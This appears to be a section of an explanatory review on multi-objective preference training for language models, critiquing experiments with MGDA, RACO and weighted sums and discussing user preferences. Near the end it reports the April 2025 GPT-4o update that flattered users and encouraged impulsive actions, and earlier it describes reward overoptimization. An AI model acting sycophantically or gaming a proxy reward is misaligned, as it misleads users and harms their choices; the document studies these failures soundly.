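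| Method | Instruction following | Honesty | Helpfulness | Truthfulness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.7 | 5.1 | 17.7 | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| DPO on total ratings | 4.7 | 6.0 | 16.9 | 11.1 | 14.6 |
| Equal weights | 5.9 | 5.2 | 19.1 | 11.9 | 14.8 |
| GroupDRO | 5.3 | 6.3 | 18.9 | 11.4 | 15.3 |
| MGDA-Normalised | 4.7 | 5.1 | 17.9 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| MGDA-Decoupled | 6.6 | 5.6 | 19.4 | 12.2 | 16.0 |

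The overall column comes from a separate question about which answer was better, so it isn't an average of the other four columns. MGDA-Decoupled was the only method with a statistically significant overall gain over the starting model, a reported 2.3 points.

MGDA-Decoupled also beat equal weights on all four objectives, but only by 0.3 to 0.7 points. On Qwen the leads were 0.3 to 1.4 points. Vári-Kakas and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that their method gets closer to the Pareto front. But they tested each method for a significant difference from the starting model, not from equal weights. GroupDRO's overall gain of 1.5 points over the Gemma starting model was not significant, so MGDA-Decoupled's lead of 1.2 points over equal weights probably isn't either.

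On Qwen, every method improved significantly on the starting model overall. MGDA-Normalised did best on honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness, while MGDA-Decoupled did best on instruction following and overall quality. The paper infers that the two methods tend towards "distinct non-dominated stationary points". That may be true, but training lasted only one epoch with a small learning rate, and may have ended well before either method reached a stationary point. On Gemma, MGDA-Decoupled beat MGDA-Normalised on all four objectives, so the trade-off between them appeared only on Qwen.

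These experiments did not include plain MGDA, although it stalled in the paper's two-parameter problem. The omission matters because MGDA-Decoupled and MGDA are identical at the start of DPO training, when all the DPO losses are equal and dividing each gradient by its loss leaves the coefficients unchanged. The methods differ only once the losses become unequal, so plain MGDA might have done about as well in a short run on similar objectives.

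The data also contained few conflicts for the methods to resolve. Vári-Kakas and colleagues note that some objectives, such as honesty and truthfulness, can be more correlated than conflicting on some prompts, and that all four datasets use the same answers. They add that DPO pulls every objective towards the reference model, most strongly when β is large, and their β of 0.5 was fairly high. They expect larger benefits where objectives oppose each other, as helpfulness and harmlessness often do.

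### RACO on summaries

Chen and colleagues tested such a case with Reddit summaries, where 60% of the pairs have opposite labels for quality and conciseness. They trained models with quality weights of 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8. They compared RACO with a weighted sum of DPO losses and with AMoPO, another method that needs no reward model.

They measured each objective by a margin on 2,000 held-out pairs. For a pair in which *y*⁺ is the better summary under that objective, the margin is

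$$\sigma\big(\log \pi_\theta(y^+|x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^-|x)\big)$$

A margin near 1 means that the model assigns a much higher probability to the better summary than to the worse one. In the paper's plots, RACO had the best combinations of the two margins on both Qwen and Llama. With a quality weight of 0.8 on Llama, all three methods improved quality, but only RACO also improved conciseness.

The definition of the margin limits where this improvement can come from. If the objectives rank a pair in opposite ways, its two margins add up to exactly 1, so no training can raise both. Suppose the held-out pairs include the same 60% share of disputes. Let *A* be the average margin on the agreed pairs, and *Q* the average quality margin on the disputed ones. Then

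$$m_{\text{qual}} = 0.4A + 0.6Q, \qquad m_{\text{conc}} = 0.4A + 0.6(1 - Q)$$

and the sum of the two is 0.6 + 0.8*A*. Only *A* can increase this sum. RACO's better front on these plots must therefore come from ranking the *agreed* pairs more confidently. On the disputed pairs, every gain for quality is an equal loss for conciseness, whichever method is used.

The margins also apply only to existing summaries, so a model could rank short summaries highly and still write long ones. For quality and faithfulness, however, Chen and colleagues used two judge models to score newly written summaries of 2,000 Reddit posts. RACO again had the best front in their plots, with the clearest advantage at weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

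When RACO was tested with and without clipping its correction, clipping made the most difference at the extreme weights and little at 0.5. Varying the size of the correction, *c*, from 0.35 to 0.45 had a small effect on Qwen, where larger values gave somewhat better quality and longer summaries.

### RACO on safety, and a judge with its own priorities

Chen and colleagues trained two versions each of Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B for helpfulness and harmlessness. One version started from the developers' instruction-tuned model, and the other from a base model that the researchers had first fine-tuned themselves. They then used GPT-5.1 to compare answers from the models trained with RACO against answers from those trained with the two rival methods. The comparison covered both qualities but gave priority to harmlessness.

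With equal weights in training, RACO's eight win rates ranged from 47% to 71%. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, they ranged from 53% to 77%. All sixteen percentages are consistent with 83 prompts and ties counted as half a win, and GAPO's evaluation also has 83 unsafe prompts. With 83 prompts, the sampling error is about 5.5 percentage points. Only six of the win rates are above 50% by more than twice that error, and none is below 50% by that much.

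These results are hard to interpret as evidence about the trade-off a user requested, because the judge applied the same priorities regardless of the training weights. If a user put a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, a model that delivered exactly that balance could lose to a more cautious model that didn't. RACO's correction tends to help the objective that would otherwise improve least, which at this weight is often harmlessness. Some of RACO's wins at 0.8 could therefore come from a shift towards the judge's priorities instead of a better Pareto front. Chen and colleagues count RACO's better preservation of harmlessness at this weight as an advantage, but a user who chose 0.8 might not agree.

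### Comparisons with a tuned weighted sum

Researchers in multi-task learning had a similar debate before these methods reached language models. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) found that simply adding up the losses, with standard regularisation and stabilisation techniques, matched or beat specialised optimisers on common supervised and reinforcement-learning problems. Kurin and colleagues suggested that many of these optimisers work partly as regularisers. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) ran large experiments on language and vision tasks and found no gains beyond what conventional training could achieve.

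There is a simple reason to take a tuned weighted sum seriously. If a method combines two gradients with non-negative coefficients, each of its steps is the same as a weighted-sum step with some other weights and some other step size. For example, suppose the agreed pairs contribute a gradient *a* to both objectives, while the disputed pairs contribute *d* to the first and −*d* to the second. Let *a* and *d* be perpendicular and equally long. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the plain weighted sum gives *a* + 0.6*d*. RACO with *c* = 0.4 gives

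$$1.33\,a + 0.27\,d$$

A weighted sum with weights of about 0.6 and 0.4 would take the same step with a 33% higher learning rate. RACO can still differ over a whole run, because its effective weights change with the gradients. To find out whether this matters, researchers have to vary the weighted sum's learning rate and training time as well as its weights.

The 2025 and 2026 studies differ in how strong a weighted sum they used.

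| Study | Weighted-sum baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 | P-GAPO mostly better at 0.4 and 0.6, slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8 |
| He and Maghsudi | one setting, weights not stated | PAMA better on both objectives with GPT-2; neither better on both with LLaMA-2 |
| Vári-Kakas and colleagues | equal weights only | MGDA-Decoupled ahead by 0.3 to 1.4 points per objective |
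| Chen and colleagues | weights of 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8 | RACO had the better front |

Li and colleagues included the weighted sum in their comparison with P-GAPO, but not in their comparison of MGDA and the two versions of GAPO. The closest baseline in the latter is Fast RL, which starts with equal weights and adjusts them during training. MGDA did no better than Fast RL overall. Each did better on one objective on PKU-SafeRLHF, and Fast RL did better on both objectives on HH-RLHF. GAPO beat Fast RL on both objectives in both datasets, which is better evidence for rescaling the gradients than for MGDA's rule on its own.

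The experiments also included merging, which averages the parameters of the two single-objective models instead of training on both objectives. Both P-GAPO and the weighted sum produced clearly better fronts than merging, so training on both objectives together seems to matter more here than the choice between those two methods.

The evidence for RACO is the strongest of the four, because it improved on a sweep of five weights across several models. But Chen and colleagues chose *c* separately for different groups of models: 0.4 for the Qwen and Llama instruction-tuned models, 0.7 for the Gemma one and 0.8 for the base models. The weighted sum has no such setting, so tuning its learning rate as carefully would make the comparison fairer. A higher learning rate might help it rank the agreed pairs more confidently, which is where RACO has its advantage on quality and conciseness. The extra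 length of RACO's steps would matter less with an optimiser that rescales its own steps, as Adam does.

These experiments suggest that combining gradients can help, but they don't show that it works better than a well-tuned weighted sum, which has the same convergence guarantee.

### Neither stationarity nor the requested trade-off was measured

The main results of the four studies don't include the length of the shortest average gradient at the end of training, so we don't know whether any of the models was close to Pareto stationary. Two models with different scores could be near different stationary points, or at different stages on the way to the same one.

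For some methods, recording this length would have taken very little extra computation. MGDA-Decoupled already computes the inner products between all pairs of gradients at each step, and these are enough to find the shortest average. Researchers would first have to average the gradients over many batches, because noise alone can make the length positive. In the noise example from the section on convergence theorems, the length estimated from one batch was about 0.45 at a point where the true value was zero. Researchers would also need a baseline, such as the length at the start of training, because the length depends on the scale of the rewards.

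The weight sweeps come closer to testing whether users get what they ask for. They show how the results change as the weights do, but don't compare any model with a trade-off that someone had specified in advance. A partial check is possible even without such a target. Suppose training finds the best model for each weighted sum, and let model X have a helpfulness weight of 0.8 and model Y one of 0.65. Neither model can then beat the other on the other's own weighted sum, so

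$$\frac{0.65}{0.35} \;\le\; \frac{\text{harmlessness lost from Y to X}}{\text{helpfulness gained from Y to X}} \;\le\; \frac{0.8}{0.2}$$

Each point gained in helpfulness should come with a loss of about 1.9 to 4 points in harmlessness. A ratio outside this range would mean that at least one run had not found the best model for its objective weights. The check has to use the training objectives, including any KL penalty, rather than scores from a separate judge.

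The experiments also provide little evidence about the effect of the starting model, because all the methods in each comparison started from the same model. Chen and colleagues trained from two versions each of Qwen and Gemma, but they also changed *c* between versions, from 0.4 to 0.8 for Qwen and from 0.7 to 0.8 for Gemma. Differences between those results could come from the starting model, the reference model or the size of the correction.

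## What people choose, and what happened in a deployed model

Reward models and AI judges scored the results of the fine-tuning experiments. But the right trade-off depends on what people want from the model, and research on multi-objective decision-making offers a way to include their preferences.

### The front as a list of candidates

In their survey, Roijers and colleagues contrast two ways of defining a solution. In what they call the axiomatic approach, researchers assume that the solution is the Pareto front. They use a utility-based approach, which starts from the fact that someone eventually has to use one policy. Choosing that policy means reducing its levels on all the objectives to a single utility, though the person may do this in their head and never write the utility function down.

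On this view, the user's utility determines which point is best, and the Pareto front is only the set of candidates. Which candidates the developer needs to keep also depends on what they assume about users. If every user's utility is a weighted sum of the objectives, the developer can drop model B from the first section's table, since no weights select it. But B may have to stay if some users require a minimum level of harmlessness.

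When the utility is unknown, Roijers and colleagues recommend preparing several policies and choosing later. One of their examples is a public transport system that must balance travel time against pollution. Its operator pays for pollution at a market price that changes constantly, and computing a new plan every day may take too long. The operator can instead prepare a set of plans that contains the best one for any price.

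In another version of the example, a new train line would spoil a beautiful view, and nobody can put a number on the loss. A committee whose members want different things might also have to make the decision. People would then choose directly among the finished plans. The survey argues that this is easier than setting weights in advance, which requires people to judge hypothetical trade-offs.

For language models, this means letting people choose between finished models. A single run that converges to a Pareto stationary point adds at most one candidate, and it adds none if another model dominates that point.

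### When users disagree

Suppose two users choose among models A, B and C, which score (9, 2), (6, 5) and (3, 9) for helpfulness and harmlessness. Each user's utility is a weighted sum of the two scores, with a weight on helpfulness of 0.8 for the first user and 0.2 for the second.

| Model | First user | Second user | Sum | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.6 | 3.4 | 11.0 | 3.4 |
| B | 5.8 | 5.2 | 11.0 | 5.2 |
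| C | 4.2 | 7.8 | 12.0 | 4.2 |

The first user ranks the models A, B, C and the second ranks them C, B, A. Pareto optimality can't determine which model to choose, because every switch from one model to another makes one of the users worse off.

Sen (1970) pointed out in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* that a Pareto optimal state can also be very unequal. A society in which one person owns almost everything is Pareto optimal if nobody else can gain without that person losing something. Similarly, a model that suits one group of users perfectly and everyone else badly can be Pareto optimal.

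Going further requires a rule for weighing one person's gain against another's loss. Sen (1999) describes social choice theory as a general approach to such decisions, including how to assess inequality. In the table, a rule that adds up the utilities selects C, while a rule that protects the worse-off user selects B.

Both rules depend on how the two users' utility scales compare. If we multiply the first user's utilities by three, the sum is highest for A and the lower of the two users' utilities is highest for C. The first user would still make the same choices between models, so we can't determine from a record of choices which scale is right.

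A model can also be Pareto optimal for the objectives but not for the people. Suppose the two users put weights of 0.52 and 0.56 on helpfulness. The first now likes C best and the second likes A best, but both like B least. B is therefore not Pareto optimal for the users, even though no other model dominates it on helpfulness and harmlessness.

Giving each user a separate model would avoid some disagreements, like those about tone or length. It would not settle how to answer someone who wants to poison a relative, because the relative has a stake in the answer and doesn't get to choose the model.

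### Stated priorities and actual choices

To test stated weights directly, researchers would ask people for their weights, train models at those weights and at others, and have the same people compare the results blind. A limited search found no such study, and few studies in which people judged different trade-offs.

Researchers often use AI judges or reward models instead. *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (2025), for example, uses a grid of weights in its evaluation to "simulate various human preferences" and scores the results mainly with reward models. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) gives an AI judge numerical weights for helpfulness and verbosity and asks which of two responses fits them better. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) uses numerical weights in training, putting instructions such as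 "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" at the start of each prompt.

These set-ups can test whether a model responds to the numbers, but not whether someone who asked for 80% would recognise the result as what they meant.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) is the largest study of people's own priorities. It analyses PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 with 1,396 participants living in 35 countries. Participants first rated from 0 to 100 how important various qualities of an AI's answers were to them. They then had a median of six conversations each, in which up to four models answered the opening prompt and the participant scored each answer. The analysis covers seven qualities and 29,347 answers from 21 models.

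The importance ratings would make poor objective weights. The averages were 89.6 for helpfulness, 80.5 for safety and 69.8 for creativity. Rescaling all seven averages to sum to one gives these qualities weights of 0.16, 0.15 and 0.13, which is close to equal weighting. Participants rated almost everything as important, but the survey didn't measure how much of one quality they would give up for another.

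A quality's importance can differ from its influence on a choice, as the ratings for safety show. After each conversation, participants rated the answer they had liked best, and safety received the highest average of the seven qualities, 85.1. As a reason for choosing that answer, safety averaged only 72.1, compared with 82.6 for helpfulness, probably because the other answers were usually safe too.

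Whether stated priorities matched the scores depended on how the researchers measured each quality. Participants who prioritised a quality tended to prefer answers from models that other participants saw as strong on it, but not answers that did better on a text measure designed to capture it. Features that the survey didn't mention, such as length, formatting and refusal language, were at least as strongly associated with the scores as these text measures were.

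Concrete requests were more informative. Participants whose written feedback asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their scores, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. A developer might therefore learn more from "make it shorter" than from a rating of each objective's importance.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu also tried to predict choices held out of the analysis. Information about the individual participant improved the predictions by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of participants in general improved them by 1.11. People differed consistently in how much they valued some features, especially length, but six conversations were too few to estimate these differences well. So the small gain from individual information doesn't show that everyone wants the same trade-off.

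### How a preferred setting changes with time

People's opinion of the model they choose may also change as they use it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied this with a version of Llama 3.1 whose warmth they could adjust. They made the model more or less likely to act like a friend by adding a vector to its internal activations at one of five strengths, from cold and formal to very warm.

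In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults each used one randomly assigned setting for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

Participants found moderately warm models the most appealing, and stronger warmth put them off. This fits a preference for an intermediate trade-off, such as model B. But the study controlled warmth through steering strength, without objective weights or a Pareto front. Each participant also saw only one level of warmth, so the result describes average ratings across groups, not which level any individual would have picked.

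Participants rated the warm models more engaging than the cold ones, but the gap shrank from 11 points on a 100-point scale in the first session to 4 points by the twentieth. They did not find the warm models more helpful overall, and four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. The warm models did make people sadder when conversations ended.

If developers had set the model's warmth from ratings of first conversations, they would have overestimated how much people would enjoy it later. Someone could choose a model after one conversation and regret it after twenty, so a utility function has to specify when people judge the model as well as what they judge.

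### Weights inferred from choices

Instead of asking for weights, a developer can estimate them from the answers people pick. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, model each user's reward as a weighted sum of several base rewards:

$$r_i(x,y) = \lambda_i^1\phi^1(x,y) + \dots + \lambda_i^J\phi^J(x,y)$$

Here the λ's are user *i*'s personal weights, unlike the multipliers of earlier sections, and the φ's are base rewards that all users share. The method learns the base rewards from many users' choices, then uses the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate only the weights for a new user. It picks pairs of answers for which the prediction is most uncertain, so that each choice provides as much information as possible.

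Shenfeld and colleagues tested the method with 28 volunteers, who each chose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. They used the first 15 choices to estimate each person's weights. In the other 15, one answer was GPT-4o's default and the other was a version adapted to those weights. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57.4% to 76.6%).

This is encouraging, especially since the base rewards came from simulated users. But the comparison was with a default model, so it can't show that the volunteers preferred their *own* weights. If the adaptation improved answers in a way most people like, the volunteers might have chosen answers based on someone else's weights just as often.

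A crossed comparison can separate these explanations, and *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a small one. Its method estimates weights from choices and uses them to average the parameters of several models, each trained on one reward. One of the paper's authors chose between image captions while playing two roles, a picture-book writer and a magazine editor, and the method built a model for each role.

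On 100 new images, the author in the picture-book role preferred the picture-book model 89 times and the magazine model 5 times, with 6 ties. In the magazine role, the author preferred the magazine model 93 times and the picture-book model 3 times, with 4 ties. A general improvement in quality can't explain why the preference reversed with the role. But the author was the only judge, knew the hypothesis, and was following written instructions, so the result shows only that the method can work.

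Most of the paper's evidence comes from users simulated by language models. With 100 choices per simulated user, the personalised models beat an equal-weight average in 91.7% of decided comparisons for radiology report summaries, 77.1% for image captions and 64.3% for stories.

But good estimates of the weights don't guarantee the best model. Shen and colleagues note that this would also require assuming that averaging the models with a user's true weights gives that user the best result any average can. In their tests with 100 choices, ordinary DPO, which trains on a simulated user's own choices without estimating weights, beat the weighted average in all three tasks. It won 62.1% of decided comparisons for summaries, 92.1% for captions and 63.9% for stories. With 500 choices, the weighted average did better than DPO on summaries.

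The weights also remain uncertain after only a few choices. In simulations with 25 choices, the intervals for the weights, after adjusting for how consistently a user chooses, had an average width of 0.191, slightly wider than the 0.171 before any choices. The estimates can still move in the right direction, which may explain why as few as ten choices improved the models. A developer could therefore give users a model they like better without knowing their weights.

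### When the objectives leave something out

All of these methods use only the rewards they are given, which may omit something people value. A point can then be Pareto stationary for those rewards even though small changes would make it better for everyone.

Take a model with two parameters, *x* and *y*, trained on the losses (*x* − 1)² for helpfulness and (*x* + 1)² for harmlessness. Suppose that *y* controls how candid the model is about what it doesn't know, and that neither loss depends on it. Two users value candour as well, so the losses they would actually want to reduce are

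$$F_1 = (x-1)^2 + (y-1)^2, \qquad F_2 = (x+1)^2 + (y-1)^2$$

At (0, 0), the gradients of the two training losses cancel with multipliers of one half, so MGDA stops. At the same point, the gradients of *F*<sub>1</sub> and *F*<sub>2</sub> are (−2, −2) and (2, −2). Every weighted average of these has −2 as its second component, so none is zero. Raising *y* would help both users, but nothing in the training losses favors doing so.

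In this example, training fails to improve candour, but it can make things worse if the qualities compete for a limited resource, such as space in the answer. Suppose a model has 12 points to divide among three qualities, and people value the product of the three. Training rewards only the first two.

| Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Candour | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |
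| 5 | 5 | 2 | 50 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Both training objectives improve at every step, as they would under MGDA. The value to people doubles at first and then falls to zero. The final model is Pareto optimal for the two training objectives but is the worst of the four for the people who use it.

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied the general problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a person cares about several attributes that compete for shared resources, but the reward covers only some of them. They give conditions under which optimising any such reward indefinitely drives the person's overall utility as low as it can go. They also show that the person can do better by updating the reward during optimisation. Combining the gradients of the included attributes, however carefully, doesn't help.

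A reward can also cover the right qualities but measure them badly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect of this on language models in 2023, using a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models to predict the large model's scores, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The scores given by the large model typically rose at first, then fell with further optimisation. Stopping early or using a larger KL penalty can therefore give a better model than training until the gradients cancel.

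Asking experts which answer they prefer may not solve the problem. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 choices that more than 736 clinicians made between medical answers. The clinicians didn't know which models had written the answers. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, with negative scores for content that was unsafe or misleading.

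The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, received a negative score for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, the highest rate in the paper's table. Llama 3.3 70B, the second least preferred of the table's twelve models, had a rate of only 6.8%. Calculated from the table, the rank correlation between preference and this failure rate is close to zero across all twelve models. The paper reports a correlation of −0.61, which doesn't match the table.

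The failure rates do not rank the models fairly, because the models did not all answer the same questions. Some had to interpret images such as heart traces, where failures were very common. Comparisons within a single vote are more informative, and in these Elhassan and colleagues found that length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than the clinicians' own scores for accuracy and harmlessness did.

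This creates a difficulty for the utility-based view. If a clinician prefers an answer but rates it as less safe, the choice and the rating imply different utilities. Elhassan and colleagues give priority to the rating in their adjusted ranking, which reverses a vote whenever the clinician scored the rejected answer higher for harmlessness or accuracy. That seems reasonable in medicine, where the patient bears the risk, but it still means deciding which judgement should count.

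### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar conflict between what users liked and what the developer wanted for them arose in a deployed product. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and it became noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025).

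OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, and writes that the signals and their relative weights shape the models' behaviour. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to make better use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that, together, they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

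An invented example shows how a modest change in the reward weights could have a large effect. A user shares a weak business plan, and the model can reply with honest criticism or flattery. The primary reward is 1 point higher for criticism, and the user-feedback reward is 3 points higher for flattery. Criticism's combined reward is 0.2 points higher than flattery's when the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, but 0.2 points lower when they are 0.7 and 0.3. If the reference model gives the two replies equal probability and β is 0.1, this change in weights reduces the trained model's probability of honest criticism from 88% to 12%.

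The reward weights are not public, and OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its account how much the new signal contributed. The case suggests that the mix of rewards can matter a great deal in a real product. It provides no evidence about Pareto stationarity, because OpenAI didn't report gradients or whether either version of the model had converged.

Before the release, results from OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

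The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try models before launch. In a shorter post on 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would put more weight on long-term satisfaction. It wrote that no single default could suit all 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, and that it planned to let users choose from several default personalities.
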